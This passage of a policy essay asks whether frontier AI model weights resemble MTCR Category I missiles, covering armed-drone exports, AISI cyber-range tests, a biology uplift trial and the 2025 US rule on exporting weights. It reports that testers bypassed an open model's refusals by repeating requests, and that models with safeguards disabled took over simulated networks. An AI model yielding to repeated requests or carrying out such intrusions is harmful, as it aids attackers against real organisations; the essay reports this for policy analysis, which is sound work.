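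That defence works better for ballistic missiles than for cruise missiles. Karp thinks the barriers to cruise missiles fell because the technology became simpler and leading MTCR members used the weapons so openly.

### Who bought armed drones, and from whom?

Armed drones are a better test of the near-ban because researchers can count the buyers and sellers. The United States had the most advanced drones and many interested buyers, but its Predator and Reaper fell under Category I.

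*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies when they first acquired them. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to obtain armed drones.

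Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, covers a longer period and counts deals instead of countries. It lists 633 transfers of military drones of every size between 1995 and September 2023, including leases and gifts as well as sales. From 2018 on, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of them (about 45), China 26% (about 18) and the United States 8% (about 6). That comparison leaves out Israel, another of the largest exporters. The dataset also counts each deal once, however many drones it covers.

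Campbell blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competition. Horowitz and colleagues likewise conclude that American restraint did not stop armed drones from spreading and left democracies at a disadvantage. Some direct evidence comes from Turkey, which started its own drone industry after it was unable to import American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*.

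But the counts only show who sold the drones. To work out how many buyers the near-ban diverted, we would need to know how many would have bought American drones without it. That number is probably well below the total of Chinese and Turkish sales, for several reasons.

A poor country that wanted a cheap drone might have chosen a Chinese model whatever the MTCR required. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from India's Takshashila Institution, describes Chinese armed drones as cost-effective and usually able to fly longer than their rivals, although they may be slower and carry less than American ones. *China's Drone Diplomacy* notes that Beijing has sometimes tied sales of advanced equipment to wider cooperation with the buyer's government.

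Politics also matters. From 2015, American policy required drone buyers to obey international humanitarian and human rights law, and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. China asked for much less. Some of its customers would have disliked the American conditions, and the United States might have refused others under any export policy.

Sales after 2020 also fit poorly with the diversion argument. In July 2020 the United States stopped applying the presumption of denial to slower drones, including the Reaper, yet Campbell found that three years later it still rarely exported armed drones. That is a short time in the arms trade, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have since put weapons on drones they got from the United States. Still, if the presumption had been the main obstacle,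 removing it would probably have increased exports more.

Turkey is an MTCR member with the same Category I obligations as the United States. It overtook China as the largest supplier of armed drones by 2021 with the Bayraktar TB2, which Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* reports was built to fall in Category II. Israel and China have also kept to drones below the Category I line, apart from two Chinese models that are no longer for export. The near-ban therefore influenced what other countries built, but they designed useful weapons that it did not cover, and those were the ones that spread.

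### How rare were the "rare occasions"?

The United States supplies Britain with Trident missiles, which is the most striking case of one member giving another a Category I system. But it is little evidence of how members apply the exception for "rare occasions", because the founders had protected that cooperation in advance.

The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) lists more recent American approvals of Tomahawk cruise missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, and of armed drones for India. All four countries belong to the MTCR.

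The United States limited the missiles that its ally South Korea could have at all. The first arrangement, in 1979, allowed a range of 180 km with a 500 kg payload. According to CSIS, the permitted range rose to 300 km in 1997, while Spector refers to an agreement in 2001. South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, after receiving assurances that it could build missiles within the regime's thresholds and larger rockets for space. The permitted range rose to 800 km in 2012, and the two governments abolished the limits on range and payload in 2021.

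Tom Karako of CSIS thinks this history shows that resisting military demand is futile. South Korea faced a heavily armed neighbour, and the limits gave way as its needs and abilities grew. But the permitted range stayed at or below 300 km for 33 years, which is a long time for an arms restriction. South Korea probably accepted American limits partly because it depended on the United States for its defence, a reason North Korea did not have.

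### How the United States loosened the rule

MTCR members can change the regime's documents only by consensus, so Russia could block a revision. The United States has instead changed how it interprets them. Since July 2020, it has treated Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour as Category II and reviewed their export case by case. The speed limit was meant to separate drones that behave like aircraft from those that behave like cruise missiles. Karako complains that the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance and added new delays and conditions.

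In January 2025, President Biden ordered more flexible reviews for missiles and space launchers as well as drones, but only for partners with strong export controls. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, his memorandum kept a general policy of not helping countries outside the MTCR develop or acquire Category I military missiles.

The memorandum excludes "complete" production facilities, while the MTCR Guidelines forbid exports of "production facilities" without that qualification. The United States Studies Centre reads the added word as an apparent narrowing of the ban. A plant that made most of a missile but still needed an imported guidance set might now qualify for approval.

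The Trump administration went further on drones in September 2025, when the State Department began to treat them like fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The department still called the MTCR an important part of American security policy.

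These changes may have less effect than their wording suggests. The United States Studies Centre points out that the January 2025 memorandum did not publicly explain which partners qualify or how officials should use their new flexibility. Licensing officers tend to avoid risks, so they may keep refusing applications, and companies that expect a refusal may not apply.

### Is the presumption self-defeating?

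Karako thinks all these reforms are too timid, an argument CSIS published in full after the September 2025 announcement. Karako agrees that the presumption "did tremendous good" when its targets were Scud-type programmes in countries such as Iraq, Brazil and South Africa. The complaint is that when the United States now refuses to sell to allies, they build their own weapons or buy from China, which does not attach American-style restrictions on their use. The United States then loses both the sale and its influence over the buyer.

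Karako also sees a risk that allies without long-range conventional missiles will decide they need nuclear weapons. Japanese leaders have already raised the idea of sharing American ones. The controls have delayed exports of defensive weapons too. Israel's Arrow 3 intercepts incoming missiles, but its booster could in principle carry a warhead, and the State Department opposed exporting the system for years before Germany was able to buy it.

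Karako would keep the Annex and the no-undercut policy, and continue to refuse exports to rivals. For close allies, he would replace the strong presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval, including for help with building missile factories. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would do part of this by removing the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

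Some of the examples are less convincing than the general argument. Karako attributes Ukraine's use of Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022 to the MTCR. By then the United States had already stopped presuming that it would deny exports of slower drones, though the earlier restrictions may have steered Ukraine towards Turkey. In 2025, according to the Reuters report that Kuramitsu cites, the United States was still withholding large drones from Ukraine because it feared that Russia would capture the technology. It might have withheld them even if the MTCR had never existed.

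The best defence of the presumption is that a government that refuses nearly everyone can turn down a partner without saying that it distrusts them. If it sells to its friends, each refusal becomes an insult, and other members can draw up their own lists of friends. Russia's list would look very different from America's. Friends can also pass on what they receive, which is a good reason to be careful with a recipient-based rule. Karako mentions that Taiwan allegedly based a missile it tested in 1978 on American technology and designs that it got from Israel, and calls this an early sign that missile proliferation to allies could be hard to contain.

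Drones may also be becoming more like the missiles that worried the founders. A report by HSFK, a peace-research institute in Frankfurt, argued for keeping drones in the regime because the next generation could replace cruise missiles. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025, finds that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles.

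Karako is persuasive about close allies that want conventional weapons and can buy or build them anyway. In their case, the presumption does little good and slows cooperation. But the Tomahawk approvals show that the United States can make exceptions for such countries without abolishing the rule, so the dispute is partly about whether it can make them quickly and predictably enough. The case for changing the default is much weaker for countries that might stop being allies while they still have the missiles.

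### When a near-ban works

Karako attributes the regime's early success to the West's technical and commercial lead, the ability of a small group of suppliers to concentrate on specific problems, and the urgency of a threat linked directly to nuclear weapons. The record mostly supports this explanation.

Having few suppliers helped export control most when the buyer could not replace them. Argentina needed European firms to build the Condor II, so pressure on a few governments could cut off its supplies. The MTCR never had that control over the trade in complete missiles, because the Soviet Union and China were outside it. By the time Russia joined, North Korea was exporting its own missiles. Iran and North Korea have since become suppliers to Russia.

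A technical lead shrinks over time even if members enforce the rules perfectly. Karp notes that better electronics and manufacturing keep making long-range rockets simpler and cheaper to develop. The lead mattered even less for drones, because many buyers were content with slower aircraft with smaller loads.

The threat also has to be clear enough for governments to give up sales over it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, the founders were responding to actual or suspected Soviet and Chinese sales, and to missile programmes in countries they could name. Bowen still attributes the regime's early troubles largely to members' disagreement about how serious the danger was. Drones were never as closely linked to nuclear weapons as missiles were, and governments wanted them for wars they were already fighting.

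Karako's three conditions all concern the suppliers, but the buyers' interests mattered too. Argentina wanted American technology, Brazil wanted help with its space launcher, and South Africa wanted to join the MTCR. The United States could offer each country something it wanted more than the missile. It had much less to offer governments that, in Karp's words, "have no interest in joining international society".

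## Is a frontier model a complete capability in the way a missile is?

Someone who obtains a model's weights skips the training, much as a country that buys a complete missile skips learning how to build one. According to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the French developer Mistral AI's page for one of its open-weight models, the company trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but a customer can run it on one server with eight. Training therefore took 375 times as many chips, and that ratio leaves out the staff, the data and the failed experiments.

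A missile is also close to ready for use when the buyer receives it, whereas a model's readiness depends on what the user wants it to do.

### The case for the comparison

Category I covers space launchers as well as missiles because the same rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. Similarly, the same frontier model weights can help a company find and repair weaknesses in its software or help an intruder find and exploit them. A government that accepted the MTCR's reasoning about launchers would not exempt a model just because most of its users were harmless.

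The MTCR also judges a rocket's range by its design and disregards operational restrictions. Judging a model the same way would mean disregarding the developer's safeguards, which people who hold the weights can often remove. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, did not need to remove the safeguards from DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that when the model refused a task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

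The MTCR also has officials assume that a rocket's tanks are full when they calculate its range, a rule that is harder to apply to models. A model's nearest equivalent to fuel is computing, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model kept doing better as its budget rose to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have helped further. Because a model has no fixed maximum budget to correspond to a full tank, officials could establish a minimum for what it can do, but not a maximum.

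### Running a trillion parameters

A model's operator needs enough chips to hold all its parameters in memory. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (about 32 billion out of a trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K2), but the next token may need different ones, so the operator normally keeps them all loaded.

The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each, and operators can save space by storing each number less precisely. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so for a model of one trillion parameters:

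- At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 2,000 GB and need at least 15 chips.
- At 8 bits, they take up 1,000 GB and need at least eight chips.
- At 4 bits, they take up 500 GB and need at least four chips.

Real systems need somewhat more. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputing centre Discoverer to a later model in the same family, puts the 4-bit file at 594 GB and the total memory required at about 640 GB. The chips also have to store intermediate results for each request, and longer requests produce more of them. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists 16 H200s for the 8-bit version, twice the theoretical minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s or four of Nvidia's newer B300s for the 4-bit version.

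Larger models need more hardware, but not an impossible amount. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in a compressed format of about 4 bits per parameter, and the file is 1,561 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight comparable AMD chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, ran the model in July 2026 on 32 older H100s, which it priced at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. That price would not stop a government or a mid-sized company. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the engineers started the software, though they were skilled and Hyperstack had a commercial reason to make running the model look easy.

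The operator also needs software. Discoverer lists Nvidia's driver and programming tools, Python and vLLM, all of which anyone can download. A closed model may be harder to run. The vLLM developers had to adapt their program to Kimi K3's design, which they could do because Moonshot was releasing the model publicly. Someone with only a closed model's weights would also need the developer's code, or engineers able to write a replacement. Under MTCR rules, a licensed buyer would not have this problem, because an export approval also covers the minimum software needed to install and operate the item.

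Model weights are complete in the MTCR's sense, even if their owner has to rent a few servers to run them. A Category I rocket also needs other equipment before it can be fired. Its owner needs propellant, a vehicle to launch it from and ground equipment, which the MTCR Annex lists separately in Category II, and has to find a warhead elsewhere. Members treat the rocket as complete because it spares the buyer the hardest part of the work, and model weights do the same.

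### What can a model do by itself?

The best evidence comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI built a practice network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

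The Last Ones was an easy target, though. AISI built weaknesses into the network and gave the models access to it. Nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later test on a harder network, a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way to break in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI and tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in all 23 runs they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only a goal, administrative control of the company's research systems. The models then ran experiments to find a way through, and built or repaired the tools they needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and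 cost $168.

This test also had large gaps. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. The simulated network also lacked the cloud services that most real companies rely on.

According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says a real attacker would still have to find a way in and avoid or outpace any security team. AISI also counts the developer's safeguards and monitoring as a barrier, but only for people who use the model through the developer. Someone who held the weights could run the model much as AISI did, with the safeguards off.

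AISI's test conditions were idealised, but so are the MTCR's. The MTCR Annex bases a rocket's range on a standard atmosphere with no wind, and does not account for missile defences. Engineers can predict fairly well how a rocket will fly in real weather, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting how a model that succeeds in AISI's simulations would fare against a well-defended company. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warns that the test does not show that the models could evade a capable security team.

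For attacks on poorly defended networks, a frontier model with ordinary hacking tools looks fairly complete. Someone has to set it up and choose a target, as with a missile, but the model can work out the attack itself.

### What can a novice do with a model?

Biology is a harder test because a language model cannot handle a pipette. It can only advise someone who does.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much that advice helps. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody received a protocol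 or any training except in safety and using AI models.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a handicap) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

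The novices may have lacked hands-on skill, which no written advice could supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which is a computer problem and should have suited the models well. The original paper counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right assembly method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench rises from 21% of the 56 to as much as 41% of the 29, though the people who got the first part right may also have been better in the laboratory.

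Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, so its null result is weak evidence about what they can do. But doing well on computer-based tasks does not guarantee success in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a much clearer gain than anyone has shown in laboratory work.

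A model that helps a novice resembles a foreign engineer who helps a country build a missile more than it resembles the missile itself. MTCR members already restrict such technical assistance for Category I rockets, so a government could justify strict controls on a model that produces expert advice about weapons. But the value of advice depends on who receives it and what equipment they have. The trial provided its novices with a laboratory, which a weights file does not include.

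### One function or many?

A model's many uses weaken the comparison more than its need for extra equipment does. A missile and a space launcher both carry a load along a trajectory and have little other use. A frontier model can translate a contract, write accounting software or tutor a student, and most of its users have no interest in attacking anyone. Category I contains no product that ordinary businesses buy in large numbers.

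Frontier models seem more like manned aircraft than missiles. The MTCR's founders left manned aircraft out partly because the market for them was too large to control the way they controlled missiles, and that reasoning would leave frontier models out too.

However, an airline needs the aircraft itself, whereas most customers of a frontier developer never receive the weights. A country can pay another country to launch its satellite without acquiring the rocket, and a company can likewise pay for a model's answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A near-ban on exporting closed weights would leave most of this trade alone, as long as governments did not treat remote access as an export.

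Some legitimate users would still lose out. AISI notes that people who hold the weights can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that the developer cannot change or withdraw. A foreign hospital with strict rules on patient records might want the weights for all these reasons. Developers could serve some of these customers from data centres in the customers' own countries, but they would need a licence to send the weights there.

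The MTCR controls software for converting manned aircraft into drones. As a compromise, a government could similarly exempt general-purpose models and control whatever turns them into weapons. This would probably do little to prevent network attacks. In the Zero Energy test, AISI gave the models a goal and a computer running Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with security tools, so there was no elaborate conversion kit for a government to control.

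### Are weights a system, software or technology?

Export-control lists sort items by type, and model weights do not fit neatly into any type. The MTCR Annex defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. A weights file contains numbers, and the instructions for using them are in a separate program such as vLLM. The weights and that program together are arguably software, but the weights alone fit the definition poorly.

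"Technology" appears to be a better match, because the Annex's examples of technical data include models, tables and algorithms, although the drafters presumably had engineering models in mind. SIPRI's 2026 analysis concludes that the Wassenaar Arrangement's nearly identical definition could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained models. But technology is controlled only in connection with a particular product. A model's weights would be missile technology only if they were required for a controlled missile to reach its specified performance, and the weights of a general-purpose model are not required for that.

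SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of a model's purpose at each stage of its development. Someone who selects and labels thousands of images of tanks has probably decided what the model is for, and many arms makers use data sets prepared specially for their products. This approach works less well for frontier language models because their developers begin with huge amounts of unlabelled text, which SIPRI does not count as a sign of purpose. National authorities also differ on how strictly to interpret "specially designed or modified", the test for software that the list does not name.

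A Category I rule would avoid most of these difficulties. Item 1 of the MTCR Annex covers any complete rocket "capable of" meeting its thresholds, and the Annex explains that this phrase applies even if nobody configured the rocket to meet them. It does not matter whether the maker specially designed the rocket to carry a nuclear weapon. SIPRI notes that a control list can also name software directly and describe it by technical parameters. If governments listed weights as a product in their own right and defined them by their capabilities, they would no longer have to show that the weights were designed or required for another controlled item.

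That would treat weights as a complete system, despite their form. This classification best fits the evidence from AISI's network attacks, which the model carried out after human testers supplied a goal. Governments would still have to decide which abilities to list, and that is much harder than choosing a payload and a range.

### Is a data centre a missile plant?

If weights were the finished missile, the rest of the training pipeline would correspond roughly to the MTCR's other terms:

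| Part of the pipeline | Nearest MTCR term | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Software for production facilities | Partly, as much of it has other uses |
| Training data and methods | Production technology | Well, if weights are a listed product and the information is not public |
| Data centre | Production facilities | Badly, because it has many other uses |
| Chips and software for running the model | Launch support | Loosely, as they also run harmless models |

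The MTCR's absolute ban on exporting plants covers only specially designed equipment and software, which can have no other use. It is a poor match for data centres, which clearly do have other uses. Mistral used H200s to train its model, and its customers can run the finished model on the same chips. The owner of a data centre can train a language model one month and run weather simulations the next.

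A government could try to get around this through the definition of production equipment, which covers machinery "specially designed or modified" for production. If a developer had rearranged a data centre's network for training, officials might call the data centre modified. But such a broad reading would also cover data centres that spend nearly all their time serving customers. The MTCR's drafters could write a narrow definition because some machines in missile factories are useful only for making missiles. AI developers depend mainly on equipment that other industries also use, so governments that want to restrict it have to list chips by their performance, as the United States has done since 2022.

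The specialised part of an AI "plant" is mostly information: the training code, the choice of data, the lessons from failed experiments and the knowledge of the staff. Under the MTCR's rules, this would count mainly as technology or technical assistance, and would face the strong presumption of denial instead of the absolute ban on production facilities. The rules would therefore be strictest for the buildings, which a capable buyer could get elsewhere, and weaker for the knowledge that makes them useful.

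A model can also help to make its successor, which no missile controlled by the MTCR can do. A buyer can take a missile apart and try to copy it, but the missile does none of the work. A model can write and test software, which is a large part of the work of training a new one. AISI estimates from data published by METR, a research non-profit, that the length of software tasks models can complete reliably has doubled about every four months since late 2024. If a model could do most of the work of developing its successor, anyone who obtained its weights would have both a finished model and most of the labour needed to develop the next one.

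If a model could help develop other models, the MTCR's reason for banning exports of missile factories would apply to its weights, since the recipient could use them to make better models. The MTCR's definitions would not cover the weights, however, because they require production equipment to be specially designed for that purpose, and a general-purpose model has other uses. The danger would also depend on the recipient's hardware. A recipient with eight chips could run a model like Mistral's but not train a replacement, while one with 3,000 could use the same model to do some of the work of a research staff. A licensing officer would therefore need to know how much computing power the recipient had, whereas an officer refusing an export of a Category I missile does not need to know whether the buyer owns a factory.

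## What did the 2025 American rule on model weights do?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export control on model weights. The rule's restrictions depended almost entirely on where the recipient had its headquarters, not on how much computing power it had.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the American control list. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on weights. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply.

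### Which models did it cover?

The entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need about 116 days to reach that total. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie. Unlike the MTCR's payload and range thresholds, which measure what a rocket can do, this threshold measured the computation used to train a model. A developer with a more efficient training method could have built a model as capable as a controlled one while staying below the threshold.

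Published weights were exempt. So were some closed models above 10^26, if published models had caught up with them. The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, exempts any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training had used at least as many operations as the larger of these two numbers:

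- 10^26
- N, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one

Suppose a company published a model whose performance would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 still would.

Nobody can look up N. The rule told developers to compare models by their scores on widely used benchmarks, but one clause referred to an "aggregate" of those scores and another to an "average". Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt. N also depends on training methods. If these improved and nobody published a better model, N would fall, and some exempt models could come back under control.

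### Who could receive the weights?

The licence requirement applied to every destination, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says, and it also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. But BIS paired it with an exception that removed the need to apply in many cases, so Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg are also right that exporters would need authorisation for "a broad set of countries".

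The exception let a company receive weights without a licence if it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in one of 19 places: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The recipient also had to be located outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards. In the AGORA text, the exception depends on the recipient's headquarters, not the exporter's, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe it as covering exports by companies from the United States and its allies.

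Under the rule, BIS would have presumed denial only when the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the 19 listed places, though law firms' summaries also differ on whether the presumption covered every application. A Japanese company whose data centre fell short of the security standards would have needed a licence, but the rule set no presumption for or against granting one. For chips, the same rule presumed approval for companies from listed places, which makes the two policies easy to confuse.

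An American cloud company could have kept weights in its own secure data centre in India, but an Indian bank seeking a copy for its office across the street would have faced a presumption of denial. The bank could still have used the model remotely, because the rule did not prohibit data-centre operators from selling access through an API. BIS said it would restrict such access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

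The security standards required operators to keep weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, vet staff, run a programme against insider threats and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. Any interface that could leak the whole file within six months had to be narrow, well defined and secured against attempts to extract the model. For a 1,000 GB file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. A few hundred people receiving answers at the same time could use that much, so most commercial services would probably have needed the stricter protection. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the standards.

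BIS also exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence under this entry.

### Weights trained in other countries

A country's export law normally covers goods that leave that country. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims control over some foreign products made with American technology. BIS wrote a new rule of this kind for model weights.

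The new rule applied to weights above the threshold if the "complete plant" that produced them, or a "major component" of it, was an advanced chip or computer on the American control list. In effect, BIS treated the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. BIS was using the idea of a plant to claim control over the product, not to ban exports of the plant, so it did not matter that data centres fit the MTCR's definition of production facilities badly.

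If the French company Mistral had trained a closed model above the threshold in Paris using Nvidia chips, it could have sent the weights to a German company under the exception. It would have needed an American licence to send them to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed denial. The rule would still have covered the weights if Mistral had fine-tuned or compressed the model.

For the policy on reviewing applications, the section refers readers to the paragraph on chips instead of the one on weights, which looks like a drafting error.

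### How close was it to Category I?

| | MTCR Category I | ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Complete rockets and drones, their major subsystems, and related facilities, software and technology | Weights of closed models |
| Threshold | 500 kg over 300 km, fixed | 10^26 training operations, or more if published models catch up |
| Review policy | Strong presumption of denial, whoever the buyer is | Presumption of denial for end users headquartered outside 19 listed places |
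| Exceptions | "Rare occasions", at the exporting government's discretion | No licence for companies from listed places that store the weights securely outside embargoed countries; permanent employees exempt |
| Assurances | Binding promises from the recipient's government on use, copying and retransfer | No promises between governments for weights; storage standards, and American licensing of retransfers |
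| Production means | No exports of production facilities | Licences for chips, with quotas for most countries |
| States applying it | 35 members | One |

Both rules make refusal the default for a complete product, whatever the buyer says it is for. But Category I treats MTCR members and outsiders alike, while BIS favored recipients from friendly countries. India, Brazil, South Africa and Turkey are all MTCR members, yet their companies would have faced a presumption of denial for weights. The American rule was therefore closer to Tom Karako's proposal for missiles, in which close allies get an easier path, than to Category I as it stands.

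It also had no equivalent of the MTCR's outright ban on exporting factories. For most countries neither on the list nor under embargo, BIS presumed approval of chip exports up to a national quota for 2025–27. The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million units equal about 750 H100s, so the quota equalled about 49,000 H100s. At full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in under four weeks.

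In practice, many buyers would have shared a country's quota. BIS also tried to control what people did with the chips. Data-centre operators could obtain far more of them by joining an approval programme, but they needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the listed places or for a company from outside them. They could fine-tune an existing model using up to a quarter of its original training operations. The rule also warned other cloud providers that helping a company from outside the listed places train a controlled model carried a substantial risk of an illegal export. BIS was still allowing chips to be sold, but regulating their use is much harder to check than whether a shipment has left a port.

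No other government had agreed to apply the entry, so none had promised not to undercut BIS's refusals. The foreign direct product rule partly made up for this. It could reach a French or Brazilian developer without the agreement of the developer's government, but only if the developer used chips that American law controlled. A developer that used other chips could sell its weights to the customers that BIS had refused.

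The thresholds also had different purposes. The MTCR's is based on a particular harm, a nuclear attack on a city, and a missile stays in Category I even if somebody publishes a complete design for it. Under the American rule, any developer in the world could raise the threshold for everyone by publishing a better model. This was reasonable, since refusing a customer something as good as what they can download achieves little. But it meant that the rule protected the lead of closed models over published ones, without setting a fixed limit on how dangerous an exported model could be. If a published model could already help someone build a weapon, a closed model with the same ability might not need a licence.

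### What were the arguments for and against it?

BIS justified the control by drawing on assessments by American intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. It argued that advanced models could help armed forces and spies, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and help governments conduct mass surveillance. It also acknowledged that the models could bring large benefits, including better access to healthcare and education, if trustworthy organisations held them securely. The exception therefore depended on where the recipient was headquartered and on its security.

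BIS's main example fits the threshold poorly. The example was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could give non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting. Such a specialised model could be dangerous even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the entry would not have covered it then. The threshold is easier to justify for cyberattacks, where AISI's later tests found that large general-purpose models could carry out much of the work themselves.

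Most public objections were about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD thought the restrictions could push countries to buy from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American companies for the AI they wanted. The quotas partly answered both complaints, because they let most countries buy substantial numbers of chips. The rule offered no quota for weights, but it did not restrict remote access, which is mostly what developers of closed models sell. This may be why the weights control attracted less attention.

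The European Commission's objection applies to weights as well. Its spokesperson said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were not on the list, so a Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial for weights that a German company could receive without a licence. Although BIS could reasonably have worried more about diversion from some countries than others, it is hard to see how the distinction would have worked inside the EU, where the two companies may belong to the same supply chain and employ citizens of both countries.

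Some prominent American technology firms also complained that the rule would hamper their business without addressing the security concerns, according to Mondaq, although other AI companies supported it. Because the rule never operated, both sides could only predict its effects.

### How did the rule end?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The Department of Commerce said that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. It also repeated the European complaint about damage to diplomatic relations.

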